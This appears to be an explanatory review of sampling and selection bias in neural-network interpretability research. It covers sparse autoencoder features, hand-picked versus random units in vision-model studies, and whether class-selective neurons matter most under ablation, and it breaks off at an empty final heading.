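# Which internal units get studied, and how that choice biases interpretability conclusions

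## Units, populations and selection rules

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does from what happens inside it. A large network has too many internal parts to examine one at a time, so researchers study a few dozen or a few hundred and draw conclusions about the whole network. Whether those conclusions are sound depends on how the researchers chose the parts. The network will look easy to interpret if they chose parts that were easy to interpret, and it will look organised around one task if they chose parts that respond to that task.

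The choice of units matters largely because the parts of a network differ in how often they respond, how much they affect the output and how easily a person can describe them. A rule that selects on one of these properties can easily select on the others too.

### Neurons, features and circuits

A unit is any internal part of a network that a researcher chooses to study. The simplest is the neuron. Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations, and a neuron is one position in that list, read after the layer's nonlinearity (a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero). A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each neuron has one activation per token. In image networks the usual unit is the channel, a detector that the network applies at every position in the picture. Language models also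 have attention heads, which move information from one token to another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a circuit as a set of such components, and the connections between them, that jointly contribute to some behaviour.

Many neurons are inconvenient units of study because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This can work because most concepts are rare, so few are active at once and they seldom interfere.

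If concepts sit along combinations of neurons, researchers need a way to find the combinations. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the layer's activations on one token, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset. Training reduces both the squared reconstruction error and the total feature activation, so most of the $f_i$ are zero on any given token. The SAE learns its features without being given concepts to look for, and people label them afterwards by looking at the text on which each one fires. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between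 512 and 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons, and did most of their analysis on one with 4,096 features.

A feature, called a "latent" in some papers, is one entry in an SAE's dictionary, with its direction and its activation on each input. A feature's activation frequency is the share of tokens on which it is active.

The word "feature" has other uses. In their survey, Barez and colleagues apply it to any representation in a model that corresponds to a concept humans can interpret. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, mean only a subspace of the activations, and treat its meaningfulness as an open empirical question. Measuring what share of features is interpretable requires a geometric definition like this one, because under the survey's definition the share is 100% by definition.

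### What it takes to call a unit interpretable

Roughly, a unit is interpretable if a person can give a short description of it that proves accurate. Bricken and colleagues require that a person can describe the inputs that activate a feature, that the description makes sense on varied data, and that the feature's effects on later layers fit the description. One of their features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. When they switched the feature off (an ablation), the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters.

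Checking thousands of features this carefully takes too long, so large studies use a proxy, often an explanation score. A language model writes a description of the feature from examples, then uses the description to predict the feature's activations on new text. The score measures how closely the predictions match the actual activations. Joshi and colleagues point out that a high score shows the description can separate activating from non-activating text, but doesn't confirm the feature's causal role.

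Other stand-ins are biased in their own ways. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) studied SAE features from Boltz-1, an open model that predicts protein structure. They showed an AI judge four stretches of protein on which a feature fired and one on which it didn't, and counted the feature as interpretable if the judge picked the odd one out at least half the time. The judge relied heavily on which amino acids the feature had fired on. A crude rule that used only the mix of amino acids did slightly better over the same 5,640 trials, with 36.3% correct against the judge's 34.3%. So "12% of features are interpretable" means that 12% passed this test, and anyone comparing two studies first needs to check whether they used the same test.

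### Population, sampling frame and selection rule

The population is all the units that a claim is about. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) notes that a researcher may want only to describe one model, or may want to treat it as a sample from a population of models. In the second case, it is unclear what a representative sample would be. The same problem exists for units inside a single model.

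The sampling frame is the list of units researchers draw from, and the selection rule is the procedure for choosing which units on the list to study. In a telephone poll, the voters are the population, the directory is the frame, and "call every hundredth number" is the rule. Voters without a telephone are not in the directory, so a better rule cannot reach them.

Researchers can have sensible reasons for narrowing the set of units they study. Of the 4,096 features in their main dictionary, Bricken and colleagues found 168 that never fired on 100 million examples and 292 that fired on fewer than one example in a million and looked odd in other ways. They reported excluding both groups, then assessed how interpretable the typical feature was among the remaining 3,636. To apply their results to the whole dictionary, a reader who counts the 460 excluded features as failures has to reduce any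 percentage by about a ninth, so 90% becomes 80%.

The problem is harder when the population is everything the network computes, because the dictionary is then the sampling frame, and probably a skewed one. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, discuss a small network that learned two yes-or-no tasks, one easy and one complicated, and performed both perfectly on new data. In the layer just before the output, the easy task accounted for over 50% of the variance in activations and the complicated one for about 5%. An SAE learns by reducing squared error, which it does most efficiently by capturing whatever varies most. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, inferred that SAEs may neglect features that vary little but still matter to the computation. Sampling randomly from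 the dictionary can't recover features it lacks. Ablation only partly solves this because, as Lampinen and colleagues note, researchers intervene on the units they have already found. They worry about a "streetlight effect", in which a whole field studies the signals that are easiest to detect.

Neuroscience has a physical version of the same problem. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) traces the practice of characterising networks one neuron at a time to neuroscience. For decades, the standard method there was to push a metal electrode slowly through the cortex until it picked up vigorous firing, and *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* describes how this biased the data towards fast-firing cells. *More than expected*, a study of the monkey visual system, also lists a bias towards cells with large electrical pulses. Modern probes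 still miss many neurons. In *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons recorded with two-photon imaging*, the number of neurons recorded per probe implied a density of about 42,000 per cubic millimetre in mouse visual cortex, but the known density of excitatory cells alone is about 90,000.

### The main selection rules

- Random selection gives every unit in the frame the same chance. Example: a computer draws 100 of 10,000 features.
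- A stratified sample comes from separate draws within groups of units. Example: 50 features from those that fire often and 50 from those that fire rarely.
- Hand-picking leaves the choice to the researcher's judgement. Example: someone browsing a dictionary notices a feature for DNA sequences and writes it up.
- Top-ranked selection sorts the frame by a score and keeps the top. Example: the 50 features whose ablation does the most damage to the model's predictions.
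- Task-driven selection takes units because they affect or respond to a chosen task. Example: the neurons whose activations best predict that a model is about to give a false answer.
- Contrastive selection takes the units that differ most between two datasets or two models. Example: the 20 features whose average activation changed most after further training.

Studies tend to combine several of these selection rules. Jedryszek and Crook drew 150 features from one band of activation frequency, between the 20th and 60th percentiles. They chose that band after an earlier sampling design had found nothing. A screening step left 141 features, of which 17 (12%) passed the odd-one-out test. They also tried selecting features by stability, meaning how closely a feature reappears when the SAE is retrained from a different random start. Of the 17 features above their stability threshold, 9 (53%) passed.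 The two groups of 17 are the same size by coincidence. The pass rate more than quadrupled even though the SAE and the test were the same. The stability filter also excluded all four features for zinc-binding sites and one for a motif found in a family of enzymes, which were among the most specific biological findings in the study.

Top-ranked lists are also fragile because a small, unusual group can fill the top places. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, ablating one of the 50 most important features raised prediction error by 0.0966 on average. The researchers then removed from the ranking the features aligned with the single direction along which activations vary most. These made up less than 4% of the active features in every SAE they examined. The average effect for the new top 50 was 0.0130, about a seventh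 of the old figure, so most of the top features' apparent importance had come from that one group. Noise is another reason for caution, since units that reach the top partly by luck tend to score lower when measured again (regression to the mean).

### Three kinds of claim

One good example can establish that a kind of unit exists, however the researcher found it. Bricken and colleagues give this kind of evidence in their close studies of features for Arabic, DNA, Hebrew and base64 (a way of writing computer data as text). They describe these features as "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze", which is fine for an existence proof. Leavitt and Morcos consider existence a weak result in general, because finding a neuron selective for some property tells us little about whether the network relies on such neurons, especially if nobody has worked out how many would turn up by chance. They allow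 an exception where there was strong prior evidence against the thing existing. That seems to fit clean single-concept features in 2023, when most of the neurons people had looked at responded to several unrelated concepts.

A claim that most units share a property needs a sample whose relation to the population is known, which in practice means a random sample or a stratified one with the right weights. Leavitt and Morcos complain that papers often skip this step and generalize from an individual unit to the network, assuming without testing that the unit resembles the others. Bricken and colleagues tested separately whether their examples were typical, by having a blinded annotator score a sample of features and neurons.

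A claim of the form "the units that do this job are like this" is about a much smaller population, the units behind one behaviour. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish research that starts from components and looks for their roles from research that starts from a role and looks for the components. Claims about a job usually come from the second kind. Most units in a random sample will have nothing to do with the job, so random sampling is close to useless here and task-driven selection is the natural rule.

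It is hard to know whether the selected units are the ones that produce a behaviour, and whether they are the only ones. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) warns that a method can pick out a small set of neurons that predicts a behaviour very well even though the set is not unique. When many neurons carry overlapping information, a different small set might have predicted it equally well. Barez and colleagues make a similar point about refusal. Researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but it doesn't follow that this direction is all there is to refusal in the model. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite a sharper case from neuroscience as a warning. Experimenters could still read task information from activity in the prefrontal cortex after excluding the individually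 selective neurons, so a study of only those neurons would have missed the information carried by the rest.

Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers name the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer their question, before choosing a method. For a claim about most units, that means stating the population, the test of interpretability and how much each unit counts. People tend to omit the last.

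### An invented example

Suppose an SAE has 10,000 features of two sorts, and suppose that within each sort the interpretable features fire as often as the others.

| | Rare features | Common features | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Activation frequency | 0.01% of tokens | 1% of tokens | |
| Share interpretable | 80% | 30% | |
| Interpretable features | 7,200 | 300 | 7,500 |
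| Firings in 10,000 tokens | 9,000 | 100,000 | 109,000 |
| Firings of interpretable features | 7,200 | 30,000 | 37,200 |

Of the 10,000 features, 7,500 (75%) are interpretable. Weighted by how often features fire, the share is 37,200 out of 109,000, or about 34%. The 75% figure is the chance of understanding a feature picked at random from the dictionary, while the 34% figure is the share of feature activity with a usable description when the model processes text. On an average token, about 11 features are active, and fewer than 4 of them are interpretable.

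The selection rules give different results on this dictionary even when everyone applies the same test without error. A random sample of 100 features will contain about 90 rare ones and give a result near 75%, while the 100 most frequent features will give one near 30%. A stratified sample of 50 rare and 50 frequent features gives a raw average of 55%, which matches neither of the two correct figures. It is still the most useful sample, because it measures both groups reasonably well and the researcher can reweight it. Weighting the rare and frequent groups by their shares of the features (90% and 10%) gives 75%, and weighting them by their shares of the firings (about 8% and 92%) gives 34%.

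The sampling frame, meaning the set of features a researcher draws from, can affect the result as much as the selection rule. A researcher might reasonably drop every feature that fires on fewer than 0.1% of tokens because there are too few examples to judge it by. That removes all 9,000 rare features, and even a random sample of the rest will be only about 30% interpretable. A hand-picked set can be anywhere from 0% to 100% interpretable, since the dictionary holds 7,500 interpretable features and 2,500 uninterpretable ones to choose from.

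## Image-network units: hand-picked and random samples

Feature visualization produces pictures of what a unit in an image network responds to. A program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's activation, until the image shows something like fur or the rim of a wheel. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert popularised the method in *Feature Visualization* (2017), using Inception V1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. They hand-picked the pictures they published, and their appendix collects units they found particularly interpretable.

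One objection is that people publish the pictures that make sense to them. Kriegeskorte had already asked in 2015 whether such pictures represent all the units in a network. Looking at more published pictures couldn't answer this, because the pictures that made no sense were missing.

### Hand-picked against random units

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested the objection with human participants. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activate a unit and nine that barely activate it, then chose which of two new photographs also strongly activates it. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The reference images were either synthetic pictures made with Olah's method or photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images.

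In Experiment I, ten people who knew something about such networks chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs. The researchers had included the photographs only as a baseline. Experiment II used 80 randomly chosen units and had 23 participants, 13 of them lay people. With the same display, accuracy was 72% for synthetic images and 91% for photographs.

Borowski and colleagues compared hand-picked and random units in Experiment I. They drew one unit at random from each of the four parallel branches in each of Inception V1's nine blocks, for a total of 36, and added nine hand-picked units. Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked units, but the difference was not significant with photographs (p = .59) or with synthetic images (p = .18). The researchers concluded that hand-picking is a minor issue.

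A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the true difference were zero. A high p-value means the data are compatible with no difference, but they may be just as compatible with a sizeable one. Each participant judged only nine hand-picked units per type of image, so a single mistake moved their score by 11 percentage points. A rough calculation that treats all the answers as independent gives a 95% margin of error of about 9 points for synthetic images and 6 points for photographs, so hand-picked units could have been several points easier without the test detecting it. When the researchers analysed both types of image together, hand-picked units were significantly easier (p = .035).

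They still judged the effect small, which is probably right for this task. But people already scored 92% with photographs, so the task left little room for a large effect.

The hand-picked units also all came from the pooling branch, compared with only nine of the 36 random units, so the comparison mixes the effect of hand-picking with the effect of the branch. If pooling units are harder than average, hand-picking helps more than the result suggests, and if they are easier it helps less. Accuracy was fairly high in all four branches, so the distortion may well be modest. The bigger problem is that only seven published units, all from one branch of one network, represent hand-picked visualizations in general. Borowski and colleagues picked the other two of the nine units themselves, because Olah's appendix had no suitable pooling unit for the last two blocks.

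### Random units from nine models

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran a larger study using only randomly chosen units. They gave online workers the two-choice task for 84 units from each of nine networks. The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and were trained on about 1 million to 400 million images. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses and analyzed the 76,000 that passed their quality checks.

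Scale did not improve interpretability. Accuracy with photographs was about 80% for every model, and none was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

The researchers chose the sample size to detect a difference of 10 percentage points between two models, which they considered the smallest difference that mattered in practice. Their calculation called for 86 units per model, but they used 84 to get a whole number of participants. The null result is therefore good evidence against a large gain from scale, but much weaker evidence against a gain of two or three points.

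The researchers also sampled from different kinds of layers in different models, so choosing units at random doesn't make the samples comparable across models. For GoogLeNet, they drew only from the last layers of each block. For vision transformers (ViTs), a newer type of image network, they drew only from the feedforward layers. For the other networks, they included normalization layers, which rescale activations.

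The 80% figure depends on the choice of images as well as units. In the standard task, the strongly activating photographs all come from a unit's top 200 or so, out of roughly 1.28 million. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on two models with less extreme photographs, from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations. Even using the 99th percentile, which only about 12,800 images exceed, caused what they call a drastic drop in accuracy. With synthetic reference images, accuracy on the harder task fell almost to the 50% expected from guessing. Units that were easy in the standard task were not reliably easy in the harder one.

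The researchers looked for separate peaks in the activation distributions, which would suggest that strong and moderate activations reflect different behaviours and that the harder task is unfair. They found a single peak that tapers off smoothly. So people who pass the standard test have mostly learned what a unit does when it activates most strongly.

### Drawing the layer first

Zimmermann and colleagues first picked a layer, with every layer equally likely, and then picked a unit within it. Convolutional networks usually have more units in later layers, so a simple random draw would have taken most of the sample from those layers. Picking the layer first spreads the sample across the network, but it also means that the average gives each layer equal weight, regardless of how many units it has.

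Take an invented network with one narrow layer and one wide layer.

| | Narrow layer | Wide layer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 64 | 1,024 |
| Average score | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Chance that one draw picks a given unit | 1 in 128 | 1 in 2,048 |
| Weight when layers count equally | 50% | 50% |
| Weight when units count equally | 6% | 94% |

The two-stage draw gives an average of (0.9 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.80. The average over all 1,088 units is

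$$\frac{64 \times 0.9 + 1{,}024 \times 0.7}{1{,}088} \approx 0.71$$

The 0.80 is the expected score of a unit from a typical layer, and the 0.71 is the expected score of a typical unit. Reporting 0.80 as the interpretability of the average unit would be a mistake, because each unit in the narrow layer was 16 times as likely to enter the sample as each unit in the wide layer. Reweighting fixes this, as it did for rare and common features, but it makes the estimate less precise, because with 42 units from each layer, half the sample would carry 94% of the weight.

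Experiment I has the same property, since Borowski and colleagues drew one random unit per branch per block however many units the branch contained.

### Every unit in 835 models

Sampling is only necessary because people are expensive. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model that rates how similar two images look to people. Each of the two new photographs gets a number $\Delta$: its average similarity to the strongly activating reference images minus its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

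$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(\Delta_+ - \Delta_-)\big)$$

where $\Delta_+$ belongs to the photograph that activates the unit strongly, $\Delta_-$ belongs to the other one, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The researchers set the constant $\alpha$ so that the results roughly matched the range of human scores. A unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 trials.

The automated and human scores had a correlation of 0.80 across the units that people had already judged. Because the human scores were noisy, even a perfect measure would have reached only about 0.82.

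The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. Model averages ran from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet came first. Its good 2023 result, based on 84 units, therefore held for all the units outside the first and last layers. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had worked on the network that ranked as the most interpretable of the 835, so their choice of network also made the method look better.

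Differences between units were much larger than differences between models. For GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, another convolutional network, the researchers selected the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units that no person had yet judged. The top units' scores averaged 0.99 in both networks, and the bottom units' scores averaged 0.63 and 0.59. Another 236 participants then did the two-choice task on these units, and their accuracy was close to the predictions. Accuracy on random units fell between the two groups. Hand-picking had a small effect in Experiment I probably because judging pictures by eye is a much weaker filter than ranking units on the test itself.

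The models differed mostly in their lowest-scoring units. The best units scored about 0.95 in almost every model, but some models also had a separate cluster of units scoring only slightly above 0.5, so a gallery of good examples would look much the same for all of them.

In the full count, wider layers tended to score higher, at least among convolutional and linear layers, and so did deeper layers over most of the network. The two-stage draw counts layers equally, which gave too high a figure for the average unit in the invented network because the narrow layer scored higher. In real networks it may more often give too low a figure, although scores differed by only a few points between layers.

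The 2024 result on scale is more pessimistic than the 2023 one. More accurate classifiers had less interpretable units, with a correlation of roughly −0.5. Other measures give different results. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) computes how clear and how mixed a unit's concepts are, and reports that less accurate convolutional networks usually score lower, as do ViTs.

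### Problems with the two-choice task

All the figures from the two-choice task depend on the assumption that people who choose correctly have understood the unit. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested this by replacing the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, which carry almost no information about it. Participants should have scored 50%, the chance level, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a ViT, apparently because they could still rule out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating images.

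Accounting for baselines changes how the models compare. In the 2023 scores, ResNet-50 was ahead of the ViT, 83% to 80%, but the ViT was further above its own baseline, by about 27 points compared with about 23 for ResNet-50. The automated score has a similar problem, since an untrained ResNet-50 already scored well above chance.

Colin and colleagues changed both the task and the selection rule. They trained SAEs on six ViTs and asked people to click where a feature would fire on a new image. They used the same 559 images for every model and, for each image, selected the three features that contributed most to the model's classification. The same feature could be selected for many images, so the 1,677 trials per model covered only 500 to 1,300 different features. The sample therefore represents the features a classifier relies on for ordinary photographs, not the whole dictionary.

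With this method, all four foundation models (large models trained for general use) scored between 71 and 80, where 50 is chance, while an ordinary classifier of similar size scored 86. Interpretability didn't correlate with performance on any of the tasks tested. This result fits the 2023 finding that more capable models are not more interpretable, though it used different units and a different test. It doesn't reproduce the negative correlation found in 2024, but six models is a small sample for detecting one.

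In their pilot study, testing more features did more to stabilize the estimate for a whole model than testing each feature more often.

### Judging descriptions on more than the strongest inputs

Many researchers now describe units in words, and the usual human check is to show raters a unit's strongest images and ask whether the description fits. Suppose a unit responds only to dalmatians and someone describes it as "animals". The description fits all the top images, but most animals don't activate the unit. The check measures only recall, which is how much of the unit's strong activity the description covers, so it can't penalise a description for being too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen and Yan, 2025) found that many common scoring methods fail simple sanity checks and give the same score even after massive changes to the labels that mark which images contain the concept.

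Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, instead measured how well a description tracks the unit over the whole image set:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{(a_i - \mu_a)(c_i - \mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

Here $a_i$ is the unit's activation on image $i$, $c_i$ is how likely the image is to contain the described concept, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the averages and standard deviations. The result is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for an unrelated description.

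*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, the paper's 2025 version, estimates that having people label every image would have cost about $600 per description. A small random sample of images doesn't work either, because most concepts are rare and the sample may contain no examples. The researchers therefore showed raters more of the images that were likely to affect the correlation, and gave less weight to answers about images that were more likely to be sampled. The same correction turns an average over layers into an average over units.

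Researchers tested five description methods on 100 random neurons from each of two networks. The best method, Linear Explanations, averaged a correlation of about 0.21, and the other four averaged between 0.10 and 0.15. These figures combine human ratings with an image model's guesses. With the human ratings alone, the best method averaged 0.13 on one network and 0.10 on the other, and its lead over the runner-up was no longer significant.

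Rater error explains some of the shortfall, since raters mislabelled about 13% of images in a trial run. Describing each neuron with a single concept explains another part. In an automated version of the test on ResNet-50, the score for Linear Explanations rose from 0.24 to 0.38 when the method could combine several concepts per neuron (between four and five on average).

Two of the weaker methods, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, use large language models to write detailed descriptions. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the two methods' weak results partly to the uneven quality of the descriptions and partly to a focus on the most strongly activating images, which makes the descriptions too specific to cover a neuron's weaker activity. Of the five methods, only Linear Explanations was designed to fit the whole range of activations.

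## Whether the most selective units matter most

A person can describe a unit accurately without knowing whether the network relies on it. Researchers have often assumed that units with a clear description are also important, so that a unit which responds mainly to dogs must contribute a lot to recognising dogs. If that were true, studying the clearest units would do little harm.

### The class selectivity index

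Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this assumption on image classifiers. They scored each unit with an index adapted from neuroscience:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Here $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class it responds to most, and $\mu_{-max}$ is its average activation on all other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

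In an invented network that sorts photographs into ten classes, a unit that averages 4 on dogs and 1 on the other nine classes has an index of (4 − 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.6. Another unit averages 4 on each of five animal classes and 0 on each of five vehicle classes. Its $\mu_{-max}$ is 16/9, or about 1.8, so its index is only about 0.38, even though it separates animals from vehicles very well. Because the index understates how informative units like this are, Morcos and colleagues repeated their analysis with mutual information, which measures information about any number of classes, and got similar results.

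### Damage to overall accuracy

The researchers set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the network's error rose on test images. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in error was 0.095, and the network could lose many highly selective units with almost no effect. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, zeroing selective units raised the error no more than zeroing unselective ones.

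Morcos and colleagues concluded that it may be misleading to explain networks through highly selective units, or through pictures of a unit's ideal input, such as hand-picked visualizations. They left open whether this also applies to units selective for a feature, such as a texture, rather than a whole class.

### Damage to a single class

Overall accuracy averages over every class, so a large drop in one class barely changes it. With 365 equally common classes, if removing a unit lowers accuracy on one class by 50 percentage points and leaves the others unchanged, overall accuracy falls by only 50/365, or about 0.14 points.

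Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured how ablating a unit affects both overall accuracy and accuracy on individual classes. One of their networks was AlexNet, an early image classifier, which they trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Ablating a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 points on bedrooms. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, ablating the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

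The sign of the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from ablating it depended on how damage was measured. In the same set of ablations, removing selective units reduced overall accuracy less than removing other units, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more.

The damage to the worst-hit class is the largest of 365 differences, so some would probably appear even if a unit had no speciality. Zhou and colleagues therefore also ablated random directions, which are random combinations of a layer's units. This did less damage to the worst-hit class, so the specialisation is real. They also used each unit's selectivity for every class to predict which class its removal would hurt most. The prediction was right 38% of the time on networks they had not used to fit it, compared with 0.3% for a random guess.

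### Redundancy and depth

If two units carry the same information, removing either one changes little, and an experimenter who tests them separately will conclude that neither matters. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) avoided this in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* by ablating neurons cumulatively. They ranked the neurons of small, fully connected image classifiers by how much information each carried about the class, then removed more and more of them, starting from one end of the ranking.

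In a digit-reading network, removing the neurons ranked least informative across all layers did more harm than removing neurons at random, which agrees with Morcos and colleagues. When neurons were ranked within each layer instead, the more informative ones generally mattered more.

This is an example of Simpson's paradox, where a trend within each group reverses in the pooled data. Early neurons detect general patterns that later layers depend on, so they matter a lot even though each carries little information about the class. Later neurons carry more information, but many of them duplicate one another. Suppose two neurons in an early layer have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.3, and ablating them lowers performance by 4 and 6 points respectively. Two neurons in a later layer have selectivities of 0.6 and 0.8, and ablating them lowers it by 1 and 2 points. The more selective neuron in each layer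 matters more, but across all four neurons, the more selective ones tend to matter less.

Neurons can duplicate much of each other's information. In one layer of a CIFAR-10 network, 100 of the most informative neurons were enough for full accuracy, but Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 to destroy the network's ability to classify. Conversely, two neurons may each carry no information about the class but determine it together, if the class depends on whether exactly one of them is active. Ranking neurons by the information each carries individually would put both at the bottom.

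Pooling the layers doesn't fully explain the 2018 result, though. Morcos and colleagues also analysed their convolutional networks layer by layer. In the CIFAR-10 network, most of the negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. Their convolutional networks used batch normalization, which rescales activations, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in networks that used it. The type of network may therefore matter as much as the method of analysis.

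In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier to read grammatical information, such as parts of speech, from the activations of translation and language models, then ranked the neurons by the classifier's weights. For English parts of speech in a translation model, the classifier scored 69.8% using only the top 10% of neurons and 15.8% using only the bottom 10%. A large gap is expected because the ranking comes from the classifier's own weights. After retraining on each group, the scores were 89.1% and 80.6%, so even the lowest-ranked neurons held much of the information.

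Dalvi and colleagues also ranked neurons by how closely their activity matched that of some neuron in a separately trained model. Zeroing the top 50 lowered BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one, by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by about 0.5. Zeroing the top grammatical neurons hurt translation less than zeroing the top of this list, but more than zeroing the bottom. Neurons with a recognisable grammatical role therefore mattered somewhat for translation, but were not the most important.

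### The sentiment neuron

The best-known selective unit in a language model comes from Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a network with 4,096 units to predict Amazon reviews one byte at a time, then trained a simple classifier on its activations to tell positive reviews from negative ones. They found a unit that tracked sentiment by looking at how much each unit contributed to the classifier. On film reviews, that unit alone gave 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096. They inferred that it held almost all of the model's information about sentiment, and OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) announced the result in similar terms.

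But one unit can hold nearly all the information even when other units also hold it. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) removed such a unit from the classifier's inputs and retrained the classifier.

| Classifier inputs | Accuracy on short film reviews (SST) | Accuracy on long film reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76% | 92.28% |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52% | 91.46% |
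| All units except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 91.77% |

They also trained 1,000 classifiers, each on a random set of 100 units, and most beat the sentiment neuron on the short reviews. This shows that the network stores sentiment in many other units too, though the neuron may still be unusual, since each classifier used 100 units rather than one.

Leavitt and Morcos later cited this as evidence that ablating the neuron barely affects the network's ability to detect sentiment. However, Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the classifier and left the language model intact, so they tested where sentiment can be read, not what the model uses to generate text. When Radford and colleagues fixed the unit at a positive or negative value, the model generated reviews with the corresponding sentiment, although the negative reviews sometimes included positive sentences. The unit can therefore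 influence what the model generates, even though a classifier can detect sentiment without it.

### Whether selective units get too much attention

Leavitt and Morcos argue that easily described units get more study than their role in the network justifies. A network with thousands of dimensions is hard to think about, so researchers welcome the simplicity of a unit with a one-word label. The label also makes it easy to assume that the unit handles a distinct part of the task.

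They had tested how much selectivity matters in an earlier experiment. Ablation only shows what happens when a unit disappears from a network that learned to work with it, so it can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, instead changed what the network was trained to minimise:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

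Here $\mu_{SI}$ is the network's average selectivity, and a negative $\alpha$ penalises it. In a ResNet trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. Reducing it to 0.12 left accuracy at about its original level. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength the researchers tried. The most selective combination of units they could find also became less selective when they penalised selectivity, so the network hadn't simply moved its selectivity into combinations of units.

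Image classifiers evidently learn more class selectivity than they need. But the experiment compares networks trained in different ways, so it does not show which units an ordinary network uses once it has learned selective ones. Selectivity may also help during learning. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that it matters in the first passes through the training data.

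The result for individual classes is the best reply to the complaint about attention. Leavitt and Morcos's example of a strong hypothesis is that ablating neurons selective for a feature should reduce accuracy on images containing it, in proportion to the neurons' selectivity. Zhou and colleagues had already found roughly this for classes. Selective units are therefore worth studying because their descriptions help predict where accuracy will fall when they are ablated. Testing the hypothesis also requires comparing these ablations with ablating a feature's direction across many units, but Zhou and colleagues compared single units only with random directions.

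### Tests from 2025 and 2026

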